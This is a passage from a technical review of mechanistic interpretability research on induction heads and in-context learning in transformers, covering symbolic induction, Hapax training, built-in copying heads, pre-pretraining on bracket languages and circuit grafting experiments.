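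The circuit also explains less when the labels are meaningful words. When the labels for a sentence's topic were "animal" and "food", about half of the preference for the right label came from the meaning of the words and did not depend on the matching heads.

### Matching by role

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied patterns in which the words themselves don't matter. Here is an example in their format:

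```
lamp ^ river ^ lamp
oak ^ seven ^ oak
blue ^ chair ^
```

The answer is "blue" because each line has the form A B A. In other prompts the form was A B B. The words were random, so the model couldn't rely on familiar associations, but Llama3-70B was right 95 per cent of the time. The researchers identified three stages:

| Heads | Work at | Attend to | Pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | second "lamp", second "oak" | first "lamp", first "oak" | the role A |
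| Symbolic induction | end of the prompt | last word of each earlier line | the role A |
| Retrieval | end of the prompt | "blue" | the word "blue" |

To separate roles from words, they built pairs of prompts in which the same word filled different roles. Patching the first two groups of heads from one prompt into the other shifted the answer according to role, while patching the retrieval heads shifted it according to the word.

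Yang and colleagues use "induction" for any prediction based on which items have followed which in the prompt, including abstract items such as roles. They found that the symbolic induction heads were distinct from standard induction heads. But the symbolic heads largely overlapped with function-vector heads, and Wessel (2026) reports a correlation of 0.82 in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*.

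If the two groups are the same, function vectors may be the output of a kind of induction. Wessel tested this in Gemma 2-2B. Given only two words and no examples, the model completed the A B A pattern 1 per cent of the time. Adding a function vector for the pattern raised this to 86 per cent. Removing the symbolic induction heads lowered accuracy with the vector to 65 per cent on A B A and made no difference on A B B. Removing the retrieval heads lowered accuracy on A B A to 13 per cent. The vector could therefore replace much of the second stage, symbolic induction, but not the third, retrieval.

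This result does not demonstrate that function vectors are symbolic induction. The vector combined the outputs of 29 heads, only seven of which were symbolic induction heads, and Wessel multiplied it by 25 before adding it. The experiment also covered only two patterns. If the result extended to opposites and translations, the comparison between induction heads and function-vector heads would partly be a comparison between literal and abstract induction.

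### Longer matches and smoothed counts

Other extensions still match tokens but use more of the context. In a text that mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, a basic induction head at a later "San" has two candidates and no way to choose between them. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, using random tokens arranged in repeating chunks, such as b c a and c b a. The token after c is a in the first chunk and b in the second, so the model has to know which chunk it is in. Some sequences also grouped the chunks into larger repeating units.

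Three Qwen2.5 models learned to predict these sequences from the context. Induction heads in their earlier layers attended to all previous continuations, while some in later layers learned to attend to those from the right chunk. When a prompt about the two cities had just mentioned the Alamo, one of the later heads favoured "Antonio", while an early one showed little preference. Removing all induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance on the artificial sequences, but removing the same number of other heads did little harm.

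Saanum and colleagues had selected these heads with the usual test on repeated random tokens, so in this case the same heads handle both simple and more complex repetition, as reading (a) requires. They also removed a head that attends to the previous token and sits just before one of the later induction heads. The induction head still attended to previous continuations, but it mostly stopped attending to those from the right chunk.

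D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, describe mathematically what such a circuit can compute. An n-gram model predicts the next token by counting what followed the same few tokens before. Exact matches of several tokens are rare, so classical n-gram models also give some weight to shorter matches, a technique called smoothing. D'Angelo and colleagues proved that a two-layer attention circuit can do something similar. It compares the last k tokens with the k tokens before each earlier position s and computes

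```
weight(s) = exp( sum of β_r over the places r that match )

P(next = m) = ( c/V + total weight of positions holding m ) / ( c + total weight )
```

V is the vocabulary size, and the numbers β_r set how much a match at each place counts. The constant c is zero unless the text begins with a special start token.

Suppose k is 2 and c is zero. One earlier position holds x and matches both places, three hold y and match one place, and five hold other tokens and match neither. If each β is 1, the weights are e², e and 1, so x gets a probability of 36 per cent and y gets 40 per cent. If each β is 3, x gets 86 per cent and y gets 13. Large values make the circuit copy almost entirely from the best match, while small values let several partial matches outweigh it. If every β is zero, each token's probability is its frequency among the earlier positions.

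A start token gives the circuit a fixed place to send some of its attention, which has the same effect as adding a small constant to every count. Tokens not yet seen in that context therefore keep some probability. Small transformers trained on artificial sequences learned the predicted attention patterns and did at least as well as classical counting methods. One formula covers both simple and higher-order repetition, but it applies only to matches between identical tokens, so it doesn't explain translation or labelling by class.

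### A map as a by-product

Induction can also explain results that seem to require a more sophisticated mechanism. Park and colleagues (2025) arranged words in a four-by-four grid and gave models long random walks through it, in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. The models learned to predict valid next steps. Their internal vectors for the words also came to form a grid, and Park and colleagues proposed that this internal grid enabled the predictions.

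*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, published in 2026, offers a simpler explanation. Two words that appeared side by side earlier must be neighbours, so repeating an earlier step always gives a valid answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability assigned to valid steps reached about 0.90. It fell to about 0.40 without the top 32 induction heads and to about 0.30 without the top 32 previous-token heads. Without 32 random heads, it was still 0.85.

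The grid remained when the induction heads were removed, but not when the previous-token heads were. A previous-token head adds information about one word to the vector of the next, and on a walk these words are always neighbours. When the article's author gave each word a random vector and added the average of its neighbours' vectors, the result also formed a grid. This suggests that the grid is a by-product of the previous-token heads, which are one half of the induction circuit. Removing the induction heads reduced accuracy but left the grid intact, so the grid alone isn't enough for good predictions.

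The explanation is incomplete. Without its top induction heads, the model still put more probability on valid steps than the roughly 0.20 it would get by spreading probability evenly over the 16 words. The article also notes that previous-token heads work from the start of the text, but the grid appears only after many tokens.

### How far to stretch the word "induction"

These versions differ in what they match, what they carry over and which heads do the work:

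| Version | Matches | Carries over | Found by the usual induction test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | one token | the next token | yes, by definition |
| Higher-order | several tokens | the next token | yes |
| Concept | words | a word's meaning | mostly not |
| Class-based | the class of a sentence | its label | mostly not |
| Symbolic | a place in a pattern | a role | no |
| Function vector | not established | a representation of the task | rarely |

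All of these except function vectors broadly fit reading (b), since each finds an earlier case like the current one and uses what came next. The evidence is strongest for literal and class-based induction, where researchers have traced both the marking of positions and the later match. Only higher-order induction clearly uses the standard heads, so the list gives little support to reading (a).

But induction can be defined too broadly. Every attention head scores earlier positions and carries something over from them. If that alone counted as induction, the general-mechanism hypothesis would be true of any transformer and would predict nothing about its skills. The formula of D'Angelo and colleagues shows how easily a definition can become too broad, because it describes exact copying at one extreme and a count that ignores the context at the other. The word is also used for less closely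 related abilities. *Circuit mechanism for compositional induction in transformer* applies it to a small model that combines known parts in new ways.

A useful definition should therefore be testable. If a head performs induction, changing what came before an earlier item should change whether the head selects that item, and changing the item itself should change what the head carries over. The head should also work on items that never occurred together in training. The class-based heads pass the first two tests. The name-mover heads in GPT-2 would fail the first, because they copy the name that other heads haven't ruled out, regardless of the word before that name.

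Function vectors are the hardest case. If a researcher changed "big: small" to "big: cat" in a list of opposites, an induction head that attends to the changed answer should make "cat" more likely. If the change only weakened a function-vector head's signal for "opposite", that head would share the attention pattern of induction but not the copying, and calling it an induction head would make the term too broad. The experiment with plums and corn already suggests that function-vector heads differ in this way. A vector formed for one question worked for another, so the heads that build it need not look for an earlier example that resembles the new question. They might still match the final arrow with earlier arrows, but this would only locate the examples, and the model would need a different operation to extract the task from them.

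## Training models with little reward for copying (2025–2026)

Many function-vector heads start out as induction heads. A model might therefore have to develop induction before it can learn tasks from examples, as reading (c) proposes, even if the finished model hardly uses induction for those tasks. Ablating a finished model can't settle this because, as Barez and colleagues point out, it tests only what the model needs by then.

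By that point, the heads that first did the job may even have stopped doing it. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked induction heads through the training of three models with about a billion active parameters each. Of all the heads in either the earliest or the final set of induction heads, only about a third were in both. In one model, the two strongest early heads at first put over 150 times as much attention on the right token as uniform attention would. By the end of training, these figures had fallen to 3 and 1. Ablating the heads in the final set provides no information about early heads like these.

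Ablation can also miss part of what a finished model uses. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found that, in a small model, removing any single induction head except the strongest had almost no effect because the others compensated. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reported that freezing the outputs of five known induction heads in the smallest GPT-2 removed 60.8 per cent of the benefit from copying. Freezing a group of thirty heads that included these five removed 94.7 per cent, compared with a median of 1.9 per cent for random groups of the same size.

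Changing the training avoids these problems. If a skill develops in a model where its supposed prerequisite never formed, it wasn't a prerequisite. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested induction this way in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They point out that some skills do have prerequisites. Angelica Chen and others had earlier found, in a different kind of language model, that attention patterns that follow sentence structure had to emerge before the model could acquire grammatical abilities.

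### Leaving repeated pairs out of the loss

The method's name, Hapax, comes from *hapax legomenon*, a linguist's term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model reads ordinary text, but some tokens don't count towards the loss. A token is left out if the same token has already followed the same previous token earlier in the context, because an induction head could have copied it. In this example, each word or punctuation mark is a token, and square brackets mark the ones that don't count:

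```
Mrs Abernathy opened the door . The vicar thanked
Mrs [Abernathy] and closed the [door] [.]
```

The second "Mrs" counts because "thanked Mrs" is a new pair, and the second "the" counts because "closed the" is new. In the training text, the rule left out 31.7 per cent of tokens.

Hapax not only removes the reward for copying but actively discourages exact copying, and this affects some of the results below. After the second "Abernathy", an induction head would predict "opened", but the right token is "and", which counts. Whenever a token counts, copying what followed the previous token earlier in the text would have been a mistake.

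Şahin and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one in the ordinary way and one with Hapax. They tested whether each could continue a repeated sequence of 25 random tokens. At the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy was 66 per cent lower than the ordinary model's. To check whether learning from fewer tokens explained the drop, they trained a third model, leaving out the same number of tokens at random. After 5,000 of the 19,900 training steps, the ordinary model had an accuracy of 93.7 per cent, the random-masking model 93.5 per cent and the Hapax model 13.3 per cent. At least up to that point, the drop was therefore due to which tokens Hapax left out rather than how many. The researchers lacked the computing power to train the third model to the end.

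In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, most of them suddenly. Only one head in the Hapax model did, and its score rose gradually. Of the ten Hapax heads with the highest scores, six lowered the probability of the token they should have copied, compared with two in the ordinary model.

Before settling on Hapax, Şahin and colleagues tried to suppress induction heads directly. When they added a penalty for these heads' attention pattern, the model learned to copy by attending one position further along. When they reset the weights of every head that scored above 0.3 in a smaller model, that model ended up with three times as many induction heads as usual. This suggests that training selects for copying when copying helps predict the text, largely regardless of which heads do it.

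### Accuracy without strong copying

The main test used 34 abstractive tasks, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word, with five examples in each prompt. In some of these tasks only a few answers are possible, so the right one often appears in the examples and a model can copy it. Şahin and colleagues therefore also ran a version that kept the right answer out of the examples. The average accuracies, in per cent, were as follows:

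| Tasks | Ordinary, standard prompts | Hapax, standard prompts | Ordinary, answer kept out | Hapax, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Knowledge of the world (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Word translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentence-level tasks (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
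| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

With standard prompts, the Hapax model did almost as well overall as the ordinary model, despite being much worse at copying. Both models did better with five examples than with one on most tasks, so they were learning from the prompt and not just relying on stored knowledge. The Hapax model also developed function-vector heads, and removing them made it worse at these tasks.

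The sentence-level tasks are the exception. They consist of sorting news stories by topic, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and answering multiple-choice questions. These tasks have only a few possible answers, so in standard prompts the right one has usually already appeared as the answer to an earlier example. The ordinary model can copy it, but Hapax training discourages copying. On the positive-or-negative task, the Hapax model's accuracy was 17.4 per cent, compared with 64.6 for the ordinary model. Although these tasks are classed as abstractive, much of the ordinary model's success on them apparently came from copying labels. When the right answer was kept out of the examples, the ordinary model's accuracy on the positive-or-negative task fell to 2.7 per cent.

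Keeping the right answer out of the examples, however, creates the opposite bias. If the right answer is "positive", all five examples must say "negative", so a model that avoids repetition has an advantage even if it ignores the text it should judge. This effect may be large. On the positive-or-negative task, the larger Hapax model, with 2.8 billion parameters, scored 28.8 per cent with standard prompts and 86.7 per cent with the answer kept out. A model that was judging the text should not improve this much when the examples become less informative. The overall result of 22.1 against 15.1 per cent is therefore poor evidence that Hapax makes models better at learning from examples.

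The cleanest comparisons are in translation and in word forms and meanings, where answers rarely repeat and both kinds of prompt give nearly the same scores. The Hapax model did better on both kinds of task, correctly putting 78.2 per cent of verbs into the past tense, for example, compared with 55.3 per cent for the ordinary model. Fewer copying errors may explain some of its advantage, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that strong copying has to come first.

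The timing also counts against that view. When the answer was kept out of the examples, the two models began to improve at about the same point in training. In two extra pairs of training runs that timed this more precisely, accuracy stayed below 3 per cent in both kinds of model until step 3,000 and then rose in both. The change associated with induction had already peaked in the ordinary models by step 1,600. Yin and Steinhardt had seen accuracy begin to rise when induction heads appeared, but part of that early rise may have been label copying.

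### The old loss measure again

Olsson and colleagues had linked induction heads to in-context learning through the drop in loss between tokens 50 and 500. In the ordinary model, this drop grew suddenly early in training, as it had in their work. In the Hapax model, the drop shrank as training went on, even as accuracy on abstractive tasks improved. Anyone relying on this measure would have concluded that the Hapax model was losing its ability to learn from context.

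Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the measure using only texts in which an induction head could not have predicted either token. The ordinary model no longer showed the sudden change, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from the Hapax model's. The original measure had therefore mostly reflected copying, and the sudden change occurred when the model learned to copy. The in-context learning that remains on this measure develops gradually, with or without strong induction heads.

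### Weak induction heads and small models

Hapax weakened induction but did not eliminate it. If the ordinary model was still about 94 per cent accurate on random repetition at the end of training, a 66 per cent reduction would leave the Hapax model at about 32 per cent, up from 13.3 per cent at step 5,000. The Hapax model may therefore have learned some copying after that step.

A stricter version of Hapax also left out near-repeats, such as "National" with and without a space in front. This reduced accuracy on random repetition by 89 per cent relative to the ordinary model. The strict model named capitals about as well as the ordinary model (29.1 against 29.6 per cent) and was better at translation (7.9 against 4.3 per cent), but its average over all 34 tasks with standard prompts was only 10.9 per cent. It's hard to say whether reduced copying caused this low average, because the stricter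 rule left out 52.5 per cent of tokens and must also have removed a lot of other useful training.

Some induction may be almost unavoidable. Previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word, and once they exist, later heads can match on the information they provide. Şahin and colleagues inserted the output of an early layer containing such heads into a model with untrained weights. The highest prefix-matching score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, without any training on copying. The previous-token heads may also matter for more than copying. Removing the two strongest brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero but affected the Hapax model less.

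The main comparison also used only one random seed, which sets a model's starting weights. Two extra pairs of runs showed the same general trends, but they used different hardware and numerical precision. The 2.8-billion-parameter Hapax model scored 25.2 per cent with standard prompts, compared with 23.0 for its ordinary counterpart. Both are still small for language models, and accuracy was often too low to reveal much. The billion-parameter models, for instance, translated 1.7 and 2.2 per cent of Polish words correctly. The more demanding skills that only larger models acquire might develop differently.

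The strong form of reading (c), that a model needs an abrupt transition to strong copying before it can learn abstractive tasks, therefore looks wrong for tasks of this kind. A weaker form, that some matching of earlier tokens has to develop first, is still possible because no version of the experiment completely removed that matching.

### A built-in copying head

Another way to reduce the pressure to form induction heads is to provide a different route for copying. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added a copying head beside the output layer, where the model normally converts its final vector into probabilities. The new head points to earlier positions in the text and proposes the tokens it finds there. The model combines both sets of probabilities:

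```
λ     =  c · (1 − s)
P(v)  =  (1 − λ) · P_ordinary(v)  +  λ · P_copy(v)
```

The probability that the output layer assigns to copying is c, and s is the share of the copying head's attention that goes to a "nothing to copy" option. P_copy(v) is the share of the head's remaining attention that goes to positions holding the token v. Suppose c is 0.8 and s is 0.25, so λ is 0.6. If the output layer gives "Abernathy" a probability of 5 per cent and the copying head gives it 90 per cent, the combined probability is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 56 per cent. Ordinary training is enough for the model to learn when and where to copy.

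Godey and Artzi compared 1.7-billion-parameter models with and without the copying head. On a sequence of 64 random tokens repeated once, the models with the copying head had 4 induction heads, while the ordinary models had 13 to 15. The copying-head models with access to the full text still copied almost perfectly at every length tested. An ordinary model with the same access got worse as the sequences grew. When the repeated sequence had 1,024 tokens, its predictions for the second half were worse than giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability.

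Copying clearly still mattered, since the models relied heavily on the new head, but they needed fewer of the attention heads that usually do it. Induction heads became rarer in Hapax training because copying was less useful, whereas here copying was as useful as ever but the new head could do it. Both results suggest that the number of induction heads depends on how much useful copying the rest of the model doesn't already do.

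The models with a copying head also predicted tokens better when they did not copy, and scored higher on most standard tests. These gains seem to come mainly from a better training signal rather than from better copying. Godey and Artzi explain that an ordinary output layer passes back only a small part of the signal that training uses to adjust the layers below, and the copying head provides a second route for it. When they blocked this route but kept the head, most of the benefit disappeared. Models that read text one byte at a time gained nothing from the head, because their vocabulary is too small to cause the problem.

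The models with full attention raised their average score from 20.7 to 28.3 on a set of tasks with long prompts that included examples. But these prompts had up to 16,000 tokens, four times the length used in training, so the gain may come from better handling of long texts. Godey and Artzi also didn't ablate the remaining induction heads to see how much the models still relied on them.

### Grown and looped layers

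Other architectural changes make models rely more on induction. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* compares three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The first has 36 separate layers from the start. The second begins with four layers and repeatedly duplicates its middle four until it also has 36, and each copy then trains independently. The third has 28 separate layers but runs a block of eight twice, for a total of 36 steps.

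In the grown model, the twelve strongest induction heads at the end of training all descended from four heads in the original four-layer model. Ten came from two heads that were already strong before any layers were added. One of these two was not itself among the final twelve, but three of its copies were. The original head was therefore not essential to the group, though the function it learned early spread through the whole model.

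Removing many of the induction heads reduced the performance of the grown and looped models more than that of the ordinary one, both on tasks specified by examples and in predicting tokens late in a text. The models were trained on the same text, so the architecture must also affect how much a model relies on induction, although with only one training run per model, some of the difference could be chance.

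The researchers also trained small models to label pictures of handwritten characters using labelled examples in the prompt. The labels changed in every sequence, so memorising them didn't help. Grown models, looped models and an ordinary 4-layer model all learned to use the examples earlier than an ordinary 12-layer model did. This may be because all three have few separate layers to train early on.

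None of these comparisons tests whether induction had to form first, because growing and looping change much else in a model besides its induction heads. They also don't show that relying more on induction makes a model better at learning from examples. Among the large language models, the grown model finished ahead of the ordinary one on 19 tasks given by example, but the looped model finished with about the same results as the ordinary one despite relying more on induction heads.

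## Bracket languages, induction circuits and what transfers to English (2025–2026)

Hapax training discouraged copying, and researchers checked which skills still developed. Other researchers have run the opposite experiment, giving a model some structure before it sees any English and measuring whether it then learns English faster. The usual method is pre-pretraining, a short first phase, often on artificial data, before the ordinary training on text. The bracket experiments that began in 2020 had much the same design. Researchers now also check which attention heads the first phase produces and whether the model still uses them for English.

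### Four artificial languages

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, compared four artificial languages:

| Language | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Dyck | `( ( ( ) ) )` | one type of bracket, properly nested |
| k-Dyck | `( [ { } ] )` | k types of bracket, properly nested |
| k-Shuffle-Dyck | `( [ { ] ) }` | k types, each closed, but different types may cross |
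| Copy language | `1 2 3 1 2 3` | any string, written twice |

In the Shuffle-Dyck string, the curly bracket opens inside the square brackets but closes outside them. Neither pair contains the other, so the language is not strictly recursive, although each type of bracket nests properly on its own.

Hu and colleagues proposed that a useful first language has a hierarchical structure and that transformers can learn it well enough to handle longer strings than they trained on. To judge learnability, they used C-RASP, a small formal language for programs that mostly count. For every C-RASP program, there is a transformer that can carry it out. A C-RASP program can check 1-Dyck by counting, since closing brackets must never outnumber opening ones and the totals must match at the end. Shuffle-Dyck only needs a separate count for each bracket type. Counts aren't enough for k-Dyck, because "( ["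 and "[ (" contain the same brackets, but the square bracket must close first after "( [" and the round bracket must close first after "[ (". The copy language is also outside C-RASP and has no hierarchy.

They trained models with 160 million parameters on each language and then on about 665 million tokens of web text. Shuffle-Dyck with 64 types of bracket lowered the loss on English most, followed by k-Dyck, and both helped more than a first phase of ordinary text. The copy language didn't help at any training length they tried. Text that imitated Shuffle-Dyck's frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples helped less than Shuffle-Dyck itself, so the benefit depended on more than these local statistics. The ranking only partly fits the hypothesis, because k-Dyck fails one of the two conditions but still did better than 1-Dyck, which meets both.

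In the best-known result, a model with a billion parameters needed 1.63 billion tokens of English to reach a certain loss without pre-pretraining. After a short phase of training on Shuffle-Dyck, it reached the same loss with 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33 per cent fewer. About 0.03 billion of these were brackets, so each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of English.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether the model still used the attention heads from the bracket phase when it processed English. They identified the half of the heads that mattered most for predicting brackets, trained the model on English, and then replaced the outputs of the other half with averages. The model predicted English and recognised grammatical sentences better with the bracket heads kept than with the other half or a random half kept. This supports reading (a), that different skills need the same parts. But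 it doesn't show what those parts do, because heads that merely find distant tokens could produce this result as easily as heads that track nesting.

### Is the benefit grammatical?

*Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (Mita, Someya and colleagues, 2026) introduces another artificial language, MP-STRUCT, based on three operations from Chomsky's later theory of grammar. These operations join phrases into larger ones, make verbs agree with subjects, and move a phrase to the front of a clause while leaving a trace in its old place. The program that generates the text then deletes the words, so that only brackets, labels and traces remain. In models with a billion parameters, MP-STRUCT and Shuffle-Dyck each reduced the number of training steps by 29 per cent, and a simplified version of MP-STRUCT, called MP-STRUCT CORE, reduced it by 31 per cent.

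This small lead means little, because the savings varied by about 6 percentage points between runs. But MP-STRUCT CORE lies outside C-RASP, so a language can work well without meeting that condition. Mita and colleagues suggest that landmarks help. These are fixed markers beside the brackets that make it easier to match a closing bracket to its opening one. CORE did better than a language with the same kinds of brackets in random order and no markers, but the markers also enlarged the vocabulary, which may account for some of the difference.

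They found no consistent benefit from 1-Dyck, the purest case of nesting. This is weak evidence against recursion, because a model can learn 1-Dyck by counting, without a recursive procedure. The better test is k-Dyck, which did help in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether training on brackets improves a model's grammar. They trained models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. In the main set of twelve comparisons, Shuffle-Dyck raised average scores on reading, science and common-sense questions by 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points, depending on model size. Accuracy on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability, rose in nine of the twelve comparisons, but only one gain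 was larger than its own variation over the second half of training.

Training on brackets more reliably improved how well models predicted a list of nouns that appeared twice in a text. These models did better in all twelve comparisons, and in seven the gain exceeded its variation. The gain was small, about 0.06 nats on a loss of 3.3 in the 3-billion-parameter models. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that pre-pretraining helps models retrieve information from far back in the text, rather than giving them a head start in grammar.

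They also compared several kinds of artificial data. Shuffle-Dyck, MP-STRUCT CORE and cellular automata gave similar gains, even though cellular automata have no grammar. A task called Set, in which the model removes duplicates from a list, lowered the average score by 7.2 points. Their explanation is that Set only requires a model to remember which tokens it has seen, while the other tasks require it to find a specific earlier position. This is doubtful, because to turn "1 2 2 5" into "1 2 5", a model has to go back to the original list, find the number it last wrote and move on to the next new one. Predicting Shuffle-Dyck, by contrast, requires knowing which bracket types are still open, but not which opening bracket a closing one belongs to.

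### Automata, procedures and logic

Set gave much better results in Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), *Procedural Pretraining*. They trained models on simple procedures such as removing duplicates, sorting, and merging two lists. After 2.1 million tokens of this data, a model could reach its usual loss on web text with 55 per cent as much text. In a separate test, small models had to retrieve one of 30 values stored in a prompt. Pretraining on Set raised accuracy from 11 to 19 per cent when the researchers kept all the trained weights, and to 89 per cent when they kept only the attention layers. Set therefore seems to produce useful attention heads along with other weights that interfere, which may be why it did so badly in the larger models.

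*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses data that involves neither brackets nor sorting. The data consists of grids of cells in which a small random neural network determines each cell's next state from its neighbours. Each sequence uses a new network, so the language model must work out the rule from earlier grids. Pre-pretraining on 164 million tokens of this data lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's perplexity on text by about 6 per cent. It also produced 22 times as many heads with above-chance prefix matching as in a model with random weights. A random model has very few such heads, so this shows that training on automata can produce induction-like heads, but not that these heads cause the lower perplexity.

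Resetting the attention layers after the automata phase reduced transfer the most. Jiang and colleagues, however, found that keeping only the MLP blocks worked better than keeping only the attention layers for natural language, but worse for Java code. The two studies used different data and models, and comparing whole types of layer is too coarse to identify a mechanism.

In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) pre-pretrained a model with 254 million parameters on step-by-step derivations in formal logic. The model then needed 36 billion fewer tokens of text to reach 80 per cent accuracy across 17 language tasks. Its final accuracy was 87.4 per cent, compared with 80.3 after brackets and 77.3 without pre-pretraining. But the researchers included only tasks on which at least one model with pre-pretraining had reached 80 per cent, which favours pre-pretraining over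 the baseline. After about 100 billion tokens, logic and brackets had each lowered perplexity by 1 per cent.

### How well the gains hold up

The result for Shuffle-Dyck at a billion parameters came from a single run. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, repeated the experiment with three random seeds, six European languages, three model sizes and two tokenizers. Even for the smallest models, only 20 of 48 combinations of natural language, bracket language and tokenizer gave a gain in all three runs. Another 22 gave a gain in some runs and a loss in others, and six always gave a loss. English did unusually well, with gains in all three runs for seven of its eight combinations.

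The only setup that helped in all six languages was the smallest model with the Llama tokenizer and k-Dyck, the properly nested language. With that tokenizer, nesting usually did better than crossing, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. Riazhskykh and colleagues had expected Shuffle-Dyck to help more in languages where the links between words cross more often, but found no such correlation. This is further evidence that the benefit, where it exists, does not come from a close match with human grammar.

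Gains from pre-pretraining can also depend on a poor baseline. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced the cellular-automata result in a model with 400 million parameters, where automata lowered perplexity by 5.4 per cent. They then changed only the standard deviation used to draw the starting word vectors, from 1 to 0.02. This improved the model without pre-pretraining by 9.0 per cent, and the advantage of automata disappeared.

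Next they tuned the starting weights for each method. Brackets and automata, added on top of ordinary training, helped models trained on only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the gain was gone by a billion tokens. When pre-pretraining shared a fixed computing budget with text, it never produced a lower loss than using the whole budget for text. This was true even when the model had only 100 million different tokens of text, repeated many times. It was also true for a model with 881 million parameters and a budget of 50 billion tokens.

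These results are hard to reconcile with those of Yamaguchi and colleagues, whose 3-billion-parameter model did slightly better after 63 billion tokens with brackets than after 84 billion without. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured task scores, while Stern and colleagues relied mainly on loss, and the two don't always improve together. Yamaguchi and colleagues also did not vary the starting weights, and most of their comparisons used a single run. Their control, a model trained on ordinary text for the extra steps, gained almost nothing. But they reset its optimizer, the part of the training program that adjusts the weights, between the two phases, and Stern and colleagues found that such a reset makes this kind of control worse. A small benefit at large scale is therefore possible, but the evidence for it is weak.

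Stern and colleagues also found that models began to get worse at predicting the artificial data as soon as training switched to text, so pre-pretraining doesn't leave a complete skill in place for later use. This finding is still consistent with the pruning test, because a model could keep using a head for English after losing other weights that it needed for brackets.

### What survives a change of vocabulary

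*What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) follows particular circuits from one phase of training to the next, which none of the studies above did. It also compares brackets and induction in the same models. The models had 127 million parameters and 12 layers, with 12 attention heads per layer. Each was first trained on up to 100 million words of English, German, Turkish or Shuffle-Dyck, or on English with every word replaced by its part of speech. The weights of this "donor" model were then the starting point for training on new English text.

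Between the two phases, the researchers discarded the tokenizer, the word vectors and the output layer. Even the English donor therefore had to learn its vocabulary again, and only the attention heads and MLP blocks could carry anything over. The table shows how much the best donor of each kind lowered perplexity compared with a model that started from random weights:

| First phase | After 10M words of English | After 30M | After 100M | After 300M |
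|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45% | 21% | 3% | 1% |
| Turkish | 37% | 13% | 0% | – |
| German | 35% | 14% | 2% | – |
| Parts of speech | 20% | 13% | 2% | – |
| Shuffle-Dyck | 11% | 8% | 4% | 3% |

The best English donor at 10 million words had already read ten times as much English in its first phase, so this method doesn't save data. The comparison is useful because it isolates what the weights carry over. Most of the early gain can't be knowledge of English, because Turkish and German donors also gave large gains. Surprisingly, donors that had read only a million words of a natural language usually made the models worse, and Fittschen and colleagues don't know why.

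The gain from natural language closely followed the induction heads. In longer runs, the model with an English donor had its largest lead, about 30 per cent, when it had induction heads and the baseline did not. The lead shrank as the baseline formed its own induction heads, between about 15 and 30 million words. The model that started from parts of speech showed the same pattern with a smaller lead. The Shuffle-Dyck donor had no induction heads, and the model that started from it formed them no earlier than the baseline did. Its lead peaked at about 15 per cent after 4 or 5 million words, before any of the models had induction heads, so induction heads cannot have caused it.

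The induction heads also stayed in the same places. Fittschen and colleagues trained one English donor three times, each with a new vocabulary and different text, and the same three heads became induction heads every time. But three runs that started from the same random weights had no induction heads in common.

### Moving the circuit

To test whether the circuit caused the gain, they copied parts of an English donor into a model with otherwise random weights, an operation they call grafting. They also did the reverse, re-drawing the same parts at random in the donor while keeping the rest. The circuit heads were two previous-token heads and four induction heads. After 30 million words of English, the models had the following shares of the donor's full gain:

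| Parts | Grafted into a random model | Re-drawn in the donor |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 14% | 30% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |
| First layer and six circuit heads | 79% | 6% |
| Six circuit heads only | 15% | 59% |
| Six random heads only | −12% | 97% |

Grafting the first layer and the six circuit heads recovered 79 per cent of the gain with less than 8 per cent of the model's parameters. Re-drawing these parts left 6 per cent of the gain. Much of this drop came from the first layer, since re-drawing that layer and six random heads left 28 per cent. The circuit heads therefore account for the drop from 28 to 6 per cent and, in the grafts, for the rise from 37 to 79 per cent.

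The circuit depends on the first layer because a previous-token head has to attend by position, regardless of the words. The first MLP block makes this possible by adding nearly the same vector at every position. One previous-token head's score fell from 0.99 to 0.03 when the researchers set the block's output to zero, but was 1.00 when they replaced the output with its average. The head therefore depended only on the constant part of the output, which contains no information about individual words.

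### A circuit built by hand

A graft might still carry some hidden knowledge of language. To rule this out, Fittschen and colleagues wrote an induction circuit into a random model themselves. They used measurements of the donor, such as where its heads were and how strongly they acted, but copied none of its weights. The circuit has four parts:

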